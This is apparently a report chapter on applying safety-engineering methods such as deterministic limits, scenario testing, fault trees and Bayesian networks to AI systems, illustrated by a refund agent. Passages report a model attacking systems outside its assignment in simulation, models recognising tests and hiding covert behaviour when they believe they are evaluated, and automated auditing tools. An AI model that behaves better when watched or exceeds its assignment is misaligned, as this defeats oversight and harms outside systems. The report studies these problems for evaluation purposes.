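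*From nuclear safety to LLM security* (Gutfraind and Bier, 2025) offers a wider choice of measures, with more than 100 strategies adapted from engineering, medicine, military science and other fields to systems built on large language models. The strategies don't require estimates of probabilities, which Gutfraind and Bier consider impractical when attackers adapt to defences. The five categories cover robust design, detection and response, formal procedures, measures against adaptive adversaries, and long-term planning. Some strategies can support a deterministic demonstration, including building things stronger than necessary, designing them to fail into a safe state, and adding barriers that keep damage from spreading. Many others, such as expert panels and bluffing an opponent, may reduce risk but don't give an analyst a result to compare with a fixed limit.

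Gutfraind and Bier describe an earlier study in which the strategies were reviewed for one language-model system. Of these, 15 per cent were judged highly promising and new to the project, and the project had already considered or adopted another 31 per cent. This is some evidence that the catalogue gives engineers ideas, but not that the system became safer. Gutfraind and Bier also warn that overlapping safeguards add complexity and can create new ways to fail, as happened at Three Mile Island.

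### The refund agent without each of its safeguards

For the refund agent, the event is the most harmful payment it can propose, whatever the cause. If the amount field in the payment software can hold at most $999,999.99, the analyst assumes that the agent proposes that sum, or any smaller sum that would get through, for a customer who is owed nothing. The analyst also assumes that it is the busiest day of the year and that the clerk is hours behind. The criterion is that no customer may receive more than $1,000 that the retailer doesn't owe.

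The analyst now removes one safeguard at a time. Without the clerk, the cap still blocks everything above 1,000 dollars, so the worst payment that can get through is exactly 1,000 dollars. The same is true without the second model. The design passes both tests but has no margin in either.

Without the cap, only the second model and the clerk remain. The second model is also a trained model, so the analyst can't set a bound on its response, and its worst possible output is "approve". The clerk has 29 seconds per payment, and Bloomfield and Rushby note that people who supervise automation tend either to ignore it or to trust it completely. Reactor analysts count on operators for some actions, but only where they have clear instructions and enough time. The analyst must therefore assume that the second model and the clerk both let the payment through, and the customer receives 999,999.99 dollars.

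A deterministic analysis gives credit only for responses that the analyst can bound, and a clerk noticing a bad refund is not one of them. The design therefore fails, although even a tired clerk would very likely notice a refund of a million dollars for a coat. That likelihood matters when someone estimates how often such a payment would get through.

A second fixed limit would remedy this. Suppose the payment system also blocks payments that would bring a customer's total above 1,000 dollars within 30 days, and passes those claims to staff. This limit needs its own software and settings, because otherwise one mistyped number could disable both it and the cap. The table shows the largest single payment that a customer could wrongly receive.

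| Safeguard removed | Original design | With the second fixed limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 dollars | 1,000 dollars |
| Clerk | 1,000 dollars | 1,000 dollars |
| Second model | 1,000 dollars | 1,000 dollars |
| Cap | 999,999.99 dollars | 1,000 dollars |
| Payment system's limit | Not present | 1,000 dollars |

The new design passes every test but still has no margin. If the software adds 8 per cent sales tax after checking the amount, a payment of 1,000 dollars becomes 1,080 and the design fails again. Setting both limits at 900 dollars would keep the largest payment to 972 dollars, but staff would have to handle more refunds.

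The table also covers only one payment at a time. The agent could pay the same customer 1,000 dollars repeatedly, much as it refunded the sofa three times. The cap would let each payment through, but the payment system's running total would stop the second one. If the analyst removes the running total, only the second model and the clerk are left, and the design fails. For the design to withstand repeated payments too, the retailer has to make the cap apply to a running total.

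### The limits of fixed limits

An analyst who had not thought of repeated payments would have approved the design after the first table. Even with two running totals, the design has another gap. If the agent misreads a new instruction, it could pay 100,000 customers 1,000 dollars each in a day. The retailer would lose 100 million dollars, although no customer would have received more than the criterion allows. A deterministic demonstration covers only the harms written into the criteria, and these criteria did not include the total loss.

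The retailer could restore its daily stop on payments. When it was smaller, a stop at 5,000 dollars was enough, but suppose the agent now correctly pays out four million dollars on a normal day. A stop below four million would block honest refunds every such day, and a stop above it would allow more than four million in wrongful payments before it acted. The stop can't distinguish good payments from bad ones, so the limit it guarantees on losses rises as the business grows.

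Tighter limits reduce the possible harm, but they also reduce the work the agent can do. If the retailer lowered both limits to 200 dollars, staff would have to handle at least the 1,000 larger refunds a day that the clerk now only approves. At ten minutes each, that is about 167 hours of work, or 21 full-time shifts. Adelard describes the same trade-off for industrial systems, where a narrow operating range makes the AI easier to monitor but removes some of the benefit of using it. Adelard also notes that if every permitted output is safe, a random number generator would be safe too. The refund agent's demonstration would likewise be just as valid if the agent chose refunds at random, so the retailer needs separate evidence that the agent is good at its job.

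The harm an agent can do with text is harder to limit than the harm it can do with money. Suppose a customer asks the refund agent about a heater that the manufacturer has recalled, and the agent replies that it is safe to use. Capping the length of replies would not help, since even a one-word "yes" could lead the customer to use the heater and start a fire. A guard that judged the meaning of replies would have to be another language model, with no bound on its mistakes. The retailer could restrict the agent to 40 replies approved by its lawyers, which is few enough to check. But each reply would have to be harmless in answer to every question, which would rule out "yes, it is safe to use", and the agent would lose much of its usefulness.

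Advice can also do harm indirectly. In an example from the three nuclear regulators, an AI system that controls no equipment analyses maintenance records for a power plant's turbine and recommends skipping some of the work. The turbine then has more unexpected shutdowns, each of which can force the reactor to shut down too, and the reactor's protection systems have to act more often than they should. Adelard adds that a system which only supplies information can mislead operators by leaving something out, and that an omission is harder to notice than a false statement.

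Some outputs are easier to check than to produce. If an AI designs a cooling circuit, engineers can simulate the circuit before anyone builds it, so it doesn't matter if the AI fails ninety-nine times before it finds a good design. Adelard sees this as a promising use of AI, as do Bloomfield and Rushby. But it works only if the checking tool can handle the design, and Bloomfield and Rushby warn that it might not handle a very original one, just as an aerodynamic simulator might not handle a lopsided aeroplane. There is usually no such tool for business or medical advice, and the adviser may not know how the recipient will use the answer. A language model that improves someone's essay may be helping a foreign student with grammar or helping a cheat to disguise copied work, and a guard that is given only the essay can't distinguish the two.

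### Could engineers verify the model itself?

Where no external limit works, a guarantee would have to come from the AI itself. Touzet and colleagues therefore want research into provably safe systems to include verifiable components and models that people can interpret. If society wants guarantees against the gravest harms from AI that are as strict as those in other industries, developers will have to build at least some parts of these systems differently.

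Bloomfield and Rushby consider proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI" speculative. Researchers can already prove that small changes to an input won't alter the answers of some relatively simple trained models, but the methods have not worked for more complex ones, such as the model that detects objects for a self-driving car. Even that proof would not establish the most important property, that the answer is correct, because a model can give the same wrong answer to every slightly altered picture of a pedestrian. Researchers have also verified some aspects of how a model detects traffic lanes, but conventional software can detect lanes without a trained model.

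A proof also needs a precise requirement. "Never pay a customer more than 1,000 dollars" is precise, but the retailer can enforce it with a few lines of ordinary code, without verifying the model. The retailer would most like a proof that the model never gives advice that leads to harm, but nobody knows how to state that requirement precisely enough to prove. Better verification methods would not solve this problem, so hard guarantees for general-purpose advice look much further off than guarantees for machines with a narrow task.

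Verification seems more promising for small components that make a guard more capable. Bloomfield and Rushby propose giving a self-driving car several simple emergency guards, each for one kind of driving, such as slow traffic or an open motorway. A detector would recognise the conditions and select the right guard. They think this task may be simple enough for conventional software, or for a small trained model that engineers could justifiably trust. The driving model would remain unverified, but its guards could intervene less often and less abruptly than a single emergency brake.

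## Testing with scenarios

Engineers who cannot verify a driving model or a language model can still put it in chosen situations and watch what it does. In a scenario test, as in deterministic analysis, the tester fixes the situation and the standard for passing in advance, but then runs the system instead of assuming worst-case behavior. The results are evidence about the situations tested, so their value depends heavily on how the tester chose those situations.

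The method is most developed in automated driving, where regulators already require it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for approving vehicles that drive without driver supervision, such as shuttles on a fixed route. In France, the PRISSMA research project, which began in 2021, studied how to test such vehicles when they contain trained models. *Evaluer et homologuer des systèmes de mobilité automatisés et autonomes* (Arbaretier, Bohn and colleagues, 2024) summarises its results.

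### From conditions of use to a test

Testers start with the conditions in which the vehicle is meant to drive, which engineers call its operational design domain. Under the EU rules, the manufacturer sets these conditions, including the weather, time of day and type of road. PRISSMA's researchers describe them under six headings: the road itself, the surrounding area, weather and light, traffic, digital infrastructure, and the vehicle's own limits, such as its speed. Each heading has finer items under it, and every item at the finest level has its own measure. The researchers also divide a route into stretches where the vehicle will meet the same kinds of situation. They tried this on 2.4 kilometres of test circuit and 3.5 kilometres of dense Paris streets.

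A scenario begins as a description in words, called a functional scenario. In one of PRISSMA's examples, a self-driving vehicle turns at a junction on a green light. A lorry giving way there hides a cyclist, who ignores the rules and rides straight on. The engineers turn this into a logical scenario by giving a range for each quantity, such as the cyclist's speed. They can run only a concrete scenario, which has one exact value for every quantity. If they vary six quantities and try every combination of five values for each, this one functional scenario produces 5⁶, or 15,625, tests.

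The engineers also have to write down what the vehicle should do. Under the EU rules, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h on urban and rural roads must avoid a cyclist who crosses in plain view at 15 km/h or less. If something hides the cyclist, the vehicle only has to reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h, so a vehicle that brakes from 40 to 20 km/h and then hits the cyclist meets the requirement.

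Simulation lets engineers repeat a test exactly and stage dangerous scenarios without hurting anyone, but the Commission does not accept it as a substitute for the physical tests in the regulation. Some of the systems that Arbaretier and colleagues studied performed exceptionally well in simulation but failed in the real world. The researchers also had trouble drawing statistical conclusions from track tests because they could run only a limited number.

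PRISSMA's researchers assume that a trained model in a vehicle always responds the same way to identical input. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the refund agent may refuse a fraudulent claim on Monday and pay an identical one on Tuesday. The agent's tester therefore has to run every concrete scenario several times and count the failures.

### Nominal, critical and failure scenarios

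The EU regulation divides scenarios into three classes, which also fit the refund agent.

| Class | Automated vehicle | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal: foreseeable situations that are not dangerous | The car in front slows down | A customer returns a coat on time |
| Critical: unusual conditions, or conditions that expose a weakness in the design | Low sun dazzles a camera as someone steps off the kerb | A customer attaches a forged receipt |
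| Failure: part of the system breaks | A sensor stops sending data | The order records are unavailable |

Critical scenarios include conditions with an "exceptionally low probability", so some of them are rare combinations. Manufacturers can produce critical scenarios by taking nominal ones to extremes or by using a hazard analysis such as FMEA or STPA. The Commission adds that manufacturers should not limit themselves to values already in databases, since a future accident may involve a cyclist faster than any on record.

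For some critical scenarios the Commission fixes exactly how hard the test should be. Suppose another car cuts in ahead and the automated vehicle is closing on it. The time to collision is the gap between them divided by the closing speed. The vehicle must avoid a crash if that time, measured when the other car is 30 centimetres into the lane, is above a threshold:

T = v / (2β) + ρ + τ / 2

Here v is the closing speed, β the strongest braking the rules assume, ρ the delay before braking starts and τ the time the brakes take to reach full force. For a vehicle whose passengers wear seat belts, β is 6 metres per second squared, ρ is 0.1 seconds and τ is 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second, the threshold is 1.39 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds, or a gap of about 27 metres.

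If passengers are standing, the rules assume much gentler braking and the threshold rises to 3.63 seconds, or about 60 metres. At that closing speed, a robotaxi with belted passengers therefore has to avoid a car that cuts in 40 metres ahead, but a shuttle with standing passengers doesn't. The requirement applies only if the other car was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in. Like the temperature limit for reactor fuel, the threshold comes from physics and a few cautious assumptions. A crash above it counts as a failure, however rarely drivers cut in that way.

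For failure scenarios, the approval authority simulates a fault in any individual unit by feeding in the signals that the broken unit would produce, then checks how the vehicle reacts. The deterministic analysis of the refund agent similarly removed one safeguard at a time.

The standard for passing a test needs as much scrutiny as the scenario. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) sets out additional tests that the European Commission wanted before lifting a limit of 1,500 registrations a year for cars that park themselves. In one, the tester places "the smallest relevant object" in up to eight positions, including behind a curve and at the top and bottom of ramps. The car must stop each time and continue once the tester has removed the object. The approval authority decides what counts as a pass and can add scenarios.

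The manufacturer, however, specifies the object, which the Commission defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the parking system can detect and react to. A car can pass with a dummy of that size and still fail to detect a smaller child, so a reviewer should ask how the manufacturer determined the size.

Manufacturers also have to show that an automated vehicle does not increase risk compared with human drivers, both overall and in each scenario that matters for safety. Without the comparison by scenario, a manufacturer could offset extra deaths among cyclists with fewer deaths among motorists.

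### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026), an automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human. The manufacturer must provide evidence of this from simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, operate an audited safety management system, and keep monitoring the vehicles after release.

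The forum voted twice on identical rules because countries belong to two different agreements. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists the results as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* reports that countries in the 1958 agreement will accept vehicles made under the rules in another member country without further checks, while the United States, Canada and China voted under the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, but the secretary of the working party that drafted them gave the date as January 2027.

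A meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs says the UN drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict test methods with pass and fail criteria. The EU regulation, by contrast, sets its cut-in thresholds to a hundredth of a second. The UN approach can accommodate very different vehicles and roads, but reviewers must judge whether the manufacturer's scenarios are hard enough. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the international motoring federation FIA, welcomes the rules but calls them the start of an evolving framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

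### Covering the combinations

PRISSMA's researchers did not find a settled way to decide when a set of scenarios is complete enough. They still regard the number of combinations, and proving that the tests cover them, as a major challenge. The EU scenarios mostly involve two actors, the automated vehicle and one other, so the French method in *Driving scenarios for safety demonstration of automated systems* adds vehicles that hide someone or block a manoeuvre. The Cruise accident also depended on a third actor, the driver who hit the pedestrian first.

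Combinatorial testing defines completeness precisely. The tester lists the factors that might matter, gives each a few values, and chooses tests so that every combination of values of any t factors appears at least once. Such a set of tests is called a covering array. Slides by NIST (2016), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, use the example of ten settings that can each be on or off. Testing every combination of all ten takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, tests, but 13 tests are enough to cover every combination of any three settings. There are 120 ways to choose three settings out of ten, and each group of three has eight on/off combinations, which makes 960 combinations to cover. Each test covers 120 of them at once, so 13 well-chosen tests can cover them all.

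The refund agent's tester might choose ten factors with three values each, such as the price of the goods, how often the customer has already asked that day, and how up to date the order records are. That gives 3¹⁰, or 59,049, full combinations. The number of three-way combinations is much smaller:

C(10, 3) × 3³ = 120 × 27 = 3,240

Each test again covers 120 of them, so the tester needs at least 3,240 / 120 = 27 tests. A known design with 81 tests, called an orthogonal array, includes every three-way combination exactly three times. A covering array only has to include each combination once, so the smallest one has between 27 and 81 tests. NIST notes that the exact minimum is generally unknown, but even 81 tests are only 1/729 of the full set.

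If the retailer had run such tests before it limited each customer's total, at least one test would have combined a price above 500 dollars, two earlier requests that day and order records from the night before. That combination let one customer receive three refunds for the same sofa. The test could have exposed the problem if the tester had checked the customer's total and not only the latest payment. But if the tester had left the age of the order records off the list of factors, even testing all 19,683 combinations of the other nine might have missed it.

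Whether three-way combinations are enough depends on how many factors it takes to trigger a failure. Researchers at the institute examined failure reports from conventional software, including medical devices, a web browser and a web server. One or two factors triggered most failures, and none needed more than six. If that held everywhere, testing all six-way combinations would be nearly as good as testing everything.

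One likely reason is that programmers write instructions that check a few conditions at a time, such as whether the order is late and the item is on sale. A trained model has no such list of conditions, and its answer can depend on every word of a message at once. Tiny alterations to an image, for example, can change a classifier's answer, and they would be hard to express as a combination of six factors. A tester therefore can't assume that the limit of six holds for the refund agent. A covering array still guards against overlooking a combination of listed factors, but passing every test in it is weaker evidence for a trained model than for ordinary code.

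Randomness in language models weakens it further. If the agent makes the wrong payment in only one in ten runs of the sofa combination, the 81-test design, which includes that combination three times, misses the problem with probability 0.9³, or about 73 per cent.

A reviewer can also measure how many combinations a set of tests covers when the tests were chosen by another method, as NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* explains. In one of NIST's *Combinatorial coverage examples*, a conventional set of tests for spacecraft control software covered 94 per cent of two-way combinations, 83 per cent of three-way ones and 54 per cent of five-way ones. A developer of an AI system could report the same kinds of figures, and a reviewer could check them without trusting the developer's judgement about which combinations matter. The reviewer would still have to ask which factors the developer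 had left out.

### Searching for failures

Adaptive search concentrates tests where the system comes close to failing, whereas a covering array spreads them evenly over the combinations. It needs a score for each run, such as the smallest gap between the vehicle and the hidden cyclist. If the gap is three metres in the first run and two metres when the cyclist rides faster, the search program keeps the higher speed and changes something else, such as the position of the lorry. It continues until it finds a collision or the gap stops shrinking. Engineers developed a version called adaptive stress testing for a system that warns pilots of mid-air collisions. This version also scores how likely the disturbances are, so it looks for a plausible route to an accident.

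Adaptive search can find a failure that requires a combination of seven or eight factors, which a three-way array would include only by luck. But if it finds nothing, it may have become stuck. For example, the gap may shrink to one metre and then grow whichever single factor the program changes, even though changing two together would cause a crash. The method also works better with speeds and distances than with text, because a slight rewording of a complaint can completely change the refund agent's answer, with no near miss to guide the search. Because the program searches for failures, the share of its runs that fail can't serve as a failure rate for ordinary use.

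For language models, another language model can guide the search. The AI developer Anthropic released two free tools for this, Petri in October 2025 and Bloom in December 2025. With Petri, a researcher writes a short instruction, such as "see whether the agent pays when a customer claims to be a manager". An auditor model then plays the customer and makes up the results of any tools the tested model uses, such as a search of order records. If one approach fails, the auditor can go back and try another. A judge model scores the conversation for various kinds of bad behaviour. With Bloom, the researcher names one kind of behaviour, and the tool invents many situations that might bring it out, runs them, and estimates how often and how strongly the behaviour appears.

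A retailer could run thousands of such conversations overnight, far more than its staff could write. But the auditor may never test out-of-date order records, and the judge makes mistakes. Suppose 20 of 1,000 conversations contain a wrongful payment, and the judge catches 80 per cent of these but also flags 1 per cent of the harmless conversations. It raises 16 correct alarms and about 10 false ones, and misses four wrongful payments. The retailer can avoid these errors by using ordinary code to compare each payment with what the customer is owed. A developer testing for bad medical advice has no such code, so people must read a sample of the conversations, including some that the judge passed.

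### What a failure frequency means

In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In a fully simulated environment, with OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse switched off, the model attacked systems outside its assignment without being asked in 29.2 per cent of runs. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent of runs.

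Both figures give the chance of an attack in that simulated environment with the filters off. They do not mean that Astra attacks outside systems in 29.2 per cent of its ordinary work. Nobody can work out the rate in ordinary work without knowing how often that work resembles the scenario and how often the filters would stop an attack.

The same gap appears with the refund agent. Suppose it pays out in 30 per cent of test runs with a forged receipt. That same test result would mean 30 wrongful payments a day if one in 10,000 of its million daily requests contained such a receipt, but about 11 a year if one in ten million did. The EU regulation suggests a target of one death in ten million hours of operation for automated vehicles, and scenario results can contribute to such a figure only after someone has estimated how often each scenario occurs on the road. Arbaretier and colleagues point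 out that a scenario taken from a real accident may not represent normal conditions.

A conditional frequency can still be used to compare models. Astra attacked more than four times as often as Sol, and because both faced the same scenario, the comparison doesn't depend on how common that scenario is, though their ranking might differ in another scenario. The institute's result also matters for deterministic analysis, because switching off the filters removes one safeguard. An analyst who wants to rely on the model's own restraint when the filters fail needs it to hold every time, so a single attack rules out relying on it.

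### When a system recognises the test

Relying on any of these results means assuming that the system behaves in a test as it would in use. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and to run the full pollution controls only then. A trained model can develop a milder version of this fault without anyone intending it. PRISSMA's researchers worried that developers might fit a driving model too closely to the official approval tests, so they designed pseudo-random tests. A pedestrian whose movements vary from test to test is harder to prepare for than one who always crosses at the same place and speed.

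Language models can often tell a test from real use. In 2025 Needham and colleagues gave several models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Both models and people found tests easier to spot when the AI was using tools to carry out a task, as the refund agent does.

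Recognising a test matters only if it changes a model's behaviour, and there is evidence that it does. In a study published in September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, altered the written reasoning of models that sometimes hid what they were doing from their users. The models acted covertly less often when the altered reasoning treated the situation as a test, and more often when it treated the situation as real. Developers have since replaced these models, so the exact figures are out of date. More capable models may well be better at spotting tests.

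A simple calculation shows how much this could distort a result. Suppose a model recognises a share r of the tests and never fails in those, and that in the remaining tests it fails at the same rate f as in real use. The tester then observes a failure rate of

(1 − r) × f

Suppose a model never fails when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80 per cent of the tests and fails in 1 per cent of all runs, its real failure rate in that scenario is 5 per cent. If it recognises every test, the tester observes no failures, whatever the real rate is. More tests of the same kind don't help, because they only give a more precise measure of the failure rate across all tests, including the recognised ones. The tester can't easily find out what share of tests the model recognises, since it may recognise a test without mentioning it.

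A test can also overstate the danger, because a model that takes the situation for a game or an exercise might do things that it would not do to a real company's computers. So a failure in a simulation shows that the model can misbehave in that way, but it is less clear how often it would do so in a real situation.

Testers can try to make their scenarios more realistic. Anthropic's second version of Petri, from January 2026, added a check on whether the auditor's messages look like real ones. The retailer has a better option. It can copy real requests to a new version of the agent and record the payments the agent proposes without making them. These requests contain no invented customers for the agent to notice. But they arrive in their natural proportions, so the retailer would see many requests about late coats and could wait ten years for a faulty update to remove the cap.

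## Estimating the probability of a combination

The retailer cannot measure how often all of the refund agent's safeguards fail together, because it might wait years for a single case. But it can estimate how often each one fails and use those estimates to calculate how often they all do. Analysts do this with event trees and fault trees, the diagrams that Rasmussen's team used for reactors in the 1970s. For example, the agent originally had three safeguards: the 1,000-dollar cap, the second AI model and the clerk.

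### Event trees

An event tree begins with an initiating event, the first disturbance in a chain that could end in harm. The tree then splits at each safeguard into a success branch and a failure branch. Analysts who give every branch a probability can estimate how often each outcome occurs (Jackson, Raman et al., *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026).

Here the initiating event is a bad proposal, in which the agent proposes to pay a customer more than 1,000 dollars that the retailer doesn't owe. The numbers are invented:

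- The agent makes a bad proposal in 1 of 1,000 requests.
- The cap fails in 1 of 1,000 cases.
- The second model misses 1 in 10 of the bad payments that reach it.
- The clerk misses 1 in 5.

At one million requests a day, the agent makes 1,000 bad proposals a day, or 365,000 a year. The tree has four outcomes.

| Outcome | Chance after a bad proposal | Times a year |
|---|---|---|
| The cap refuses the payment | 0.999 | 364,635 |
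| The cap fails and the second model blocks the payment | 0.0009 | 329 |
| The cap and the second model fail and the clerk refuses | 0.00008 | 29 |
| All three fail | 0.00002 | 7 |

The chance of each outcome is the product of the branches that lead to it. For the worst one, counted per request, that gives:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/5 = 2 in 100 million

Strictly, the last number should be the clerk's miss rate for payments that have already got past the cap and the second model. Using the clerk's ordinary miss rate assumes the failures are independent, meaning that one doesn't make another more likely, and that assumption is often false.

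### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

A fault tree starts from the harm and works backwards to its causes, which it joins with gates. An AND gate means that all the causes below it must occur, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. The formulas are:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A), which is P(A) × P(B) if A and B are independent

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The vertical bar means "given that". The OR formula subtracts the cases in which both happen because the sum counts them twice.

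The refund agent's cap can fail in two ways. Suppose each happens once in ten years: a faulty update removes the cap and nobody notices for 53 hours, and a programmer types the wrong limit and nobody notices for 35 hours. Ten years have about 87,600 hours, so the two probabilities are roughly 0.0006 and 0.0004. An OR gate combines them into 0.001, the "1 in 1,000" of the event tree. The probability of both failures at once is less than one in a million, so the analyst can ignore it.

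Working backwards from the harm also adds a route that the event tree left out. The repeated refunds for one sofa can cause the harm without a bad proposal of more than 1,000 dollars or a failed safeguard.

A cut set is any set of events that is enough to cause the harm. It is minimal if the harm no longer follows once any one event is taken away. The refund agent has three minimal cut sets:

| Minimal cut set | Times a year |
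|---|---|
| Bad proposal, faulty update, second model misses, clerk misses | 4.4 |
| Bad proposal, mistyped limit, second model misses, clerk misses | 2.9 |
| Repeated claims for one expensive item on the same day | 12 |

For rare events, analysts multiply the probabilities within each minimal cut set and add up the results. The total here is about 19 large wrongful payments a year, and the sofa accounts for most of them. Even without numbers, the list of minimal cut sets is useful because any set with only one member, like the repeated claims, shows that a single event can cause the harm by itself. Aviation regulators forbid this for catastrophic failures.

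### Small probabilities and large volumes

At a million requests a day, a 2 in 100 million chance per request would lead to about seven harmful payments a year. To reduce that to one every hundred years, the retailer would have to make the combination about 730 times less likely.

The answer also depends on how finely the analyst divides the initiating event. Messages that trick the agent into proposing 5,000 dollars arrive once a day. On their own, they would lead to a harmful payment about once in 137 years, rare enough to be a design basis event in the bands that the US nuclear industry uses. All bad proposals together lead to seven harmful payments a year, which makes the combination an anticipated event. This is why reactor designers have to add up similar sequences before they choose a band.

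Seven a year is also only an average. These payments can happen only while the cap is missing, which is 88 hours in ten years, and during those hours they occur at a rate of 20 a day. If they were scattered at random over the ten years, the retailer would have a year without any about once in 1,500 years. But with two outages a decade, about 82 per cent of years pass without an outage, while a single faulty update can lead to about 44 payments in just over two days. A manager who expected seven a year might conclude after three years without any that the estimate had been far too high.

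### Rough bands for general-purpose AI

The refund agent's tree is easy to draw because every payment passes through known safeguards in a known order. For a general-purpose model, analysts have no fixed set of branches and lack failure counts for most branches. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore ask assessors to choose a probability band instead of an exact probability. Assessors use event trees and fault trees to describe a chain of events leading from a feature of the AI system to a harm in society.

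The assessor then picks one of nine likelihood levels. The highest covers odds from 1 in 1 to 1 in 10 within the period of the assessment, and the lowest covers anything rarer than one in a trillion. Because the nine levels span more than twelve powers of ten, some are wider than a factor of ten. There are also six severity levels, from marginal harm to global catastrophe, and a fixed table converts each pair of likelihood and severity levels into a risk level from 0 to 9.

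To find the likelihood, the assessor splits the chain into steps. In its simplest form the calculation has three factors:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a customer could talk the refund agent into editing order records, a 10 per cent chance that someone would then try it within a year, and a 5 per cent chance that a large wrongful payment would follow. The chance of all three is the product, 1 in 1,000. If each factor might be three times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1 in 27,000 to 1 in 37. Reporting a range is therefore more honest than reporting "0.1 per cent".

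Assessors can use test results as evidence for individual steps. If testers got past a safety filter in 30 per cent of attempts, the assessor considers how closely the test resembled real use, then records the result as partial evidence for the step "gets past the filter". Team members make their estimates separately, compare their reasons where the estimates differ widely, and keep the highest estimate that someone can justify. The final report card gives the highest risk level in each group, because an average could hide a severe risk among many mild ones.

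Keeping only the maximum can understate the total risk. If an assessor divided the agent's bad proposals into a thousand kinds, each occurring once a day, every kind would lead to a harmful payment once in 137 years, and the report card would show that level instead of seven a year. A second output counts the scenarios at each level, so an attentive reader could still notice the thousand entries. Choosing the highest estimate can also distort the ranking by inflating the risks on which the team disagrees most. Reactor analysts use best estimates to avoid this. Wisakanto and colleagues accept some exaggeration because they consider it worse to underestimate a catastrophe.

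### From benchmark scores to attack probabilities

SaferAI, the research organisation behind the five-industry survey by Touzet and colleagues, tries to produce actual numbers. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. They calculate the expected damage from each kind as a product of four factors:

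damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose that 100 criminal groups each try ten attacks a year, that 5 per cent of the attacks succeed, and that each success costs the victim a million dollars. The expected damage is 50 million dollars a year. If AI raised each of these four factors by half, the damage would increase about fivefold (1.5⁴), although no single change would look dramatic.

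The researchers first choose scenarios. In their example, the types of attacker, target and method combine to give 560 possibilities, which they reduce by dropping implausible pairings and favouring attacks with a track record. They then estimate the damage without AI from incident reports and crime statistics, and an expert reviews each model. To test this review, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert, and he objected to all three. This is some evidence that reviewers catch planted errors, but it comes from one person and doesn't establish that the other nine probabilities were right.

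Next, the researchers estimate what AI changes, starting from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI models. Cybench consists of 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench of 40 real software vulnerabilities that a model must find, exploit or repair. Experts have to link the benchmark scores to the probability of a successful attack, because the scores don't measure it directly. The researchers ask, for example, how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware if task X were the hardest coding task its AI could solve more than nine times out of ten.

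Structured expert elicitation is a procedure for collecting such judgements while limiting known biases. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each question, they gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay between the two limits. They discussed their answers in a workshop and then estimated again on their own.

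This took a lot of work for just one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. With ten factors and five benchmark tasks, each expert faced up to 50 questions per round. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five different experts, and one human expert checked for implausible values.

They also had to decide how many steps to divide an attack into. An expert can judge a narrow step more easily than a whole attack, and a detailed model makes it easier to see which step defenders should make harder. But an expert who estimates the overall chance of breaking into a company's network considers every way in, including some that a list of steps would omit. Small errors in the estimates also compound over many steps. A ten-step attack has a 35 per cent chance of success if each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time,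 and a 60 per cent chance if each succeeds 95 per cent of the time.

### Bayesian networks

SaferAI combines these estimates in a Bayesian network. This is a diagram with arrows from each variable to those it influences, and a probability for each variable given the ones that point to it. For the refund agent, one arrow might run from "busy day" to "clerk misses". Suppose that one day in five is busy, and that the clerk misses half of the bad payments on busy days and one in eight on quiet days. Then:

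P(clerk misses) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.2

That is the same 1 in 5 as before, but the network now includes a reason for it. Analysts can also use the network in reverse. If the clerk has just missed a bad payment, the chance that the day was busy rises from 20 per cent to 0.1 / 0.2, or 50 per cent. Analysts can revise other estimates in the same way when they get a new test result or incident report.

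In SaferAI's networks, the success of each step depends on the step before it and on the benchmark score:

P(attack succeeds) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B)

Here B is the hardest benchmark task that the attacker's AI can solve, and s₁ to sₙ are the steps of the attack, such as getting into the network and gaining wider access. Every step is necessary, so the researchers ask how often attackers who have completed one step also complete the next. When either of two techniques is enough for a step, they use the OR formula.

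SaferAI combines the experts' ranges by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each factor from an expert's range, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of results. To apply the same reasoning to the refund agent, suppose each of its four numbers has a 90 per cent chance of being within a factor of three of the truth. If the errors are unrelated and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, they partly cancel, and the product has a 90 per cent chance of being within a factor of 3^√4, or nine. The estimate of seven harmful payments a year becomes a range from just under one to 66.

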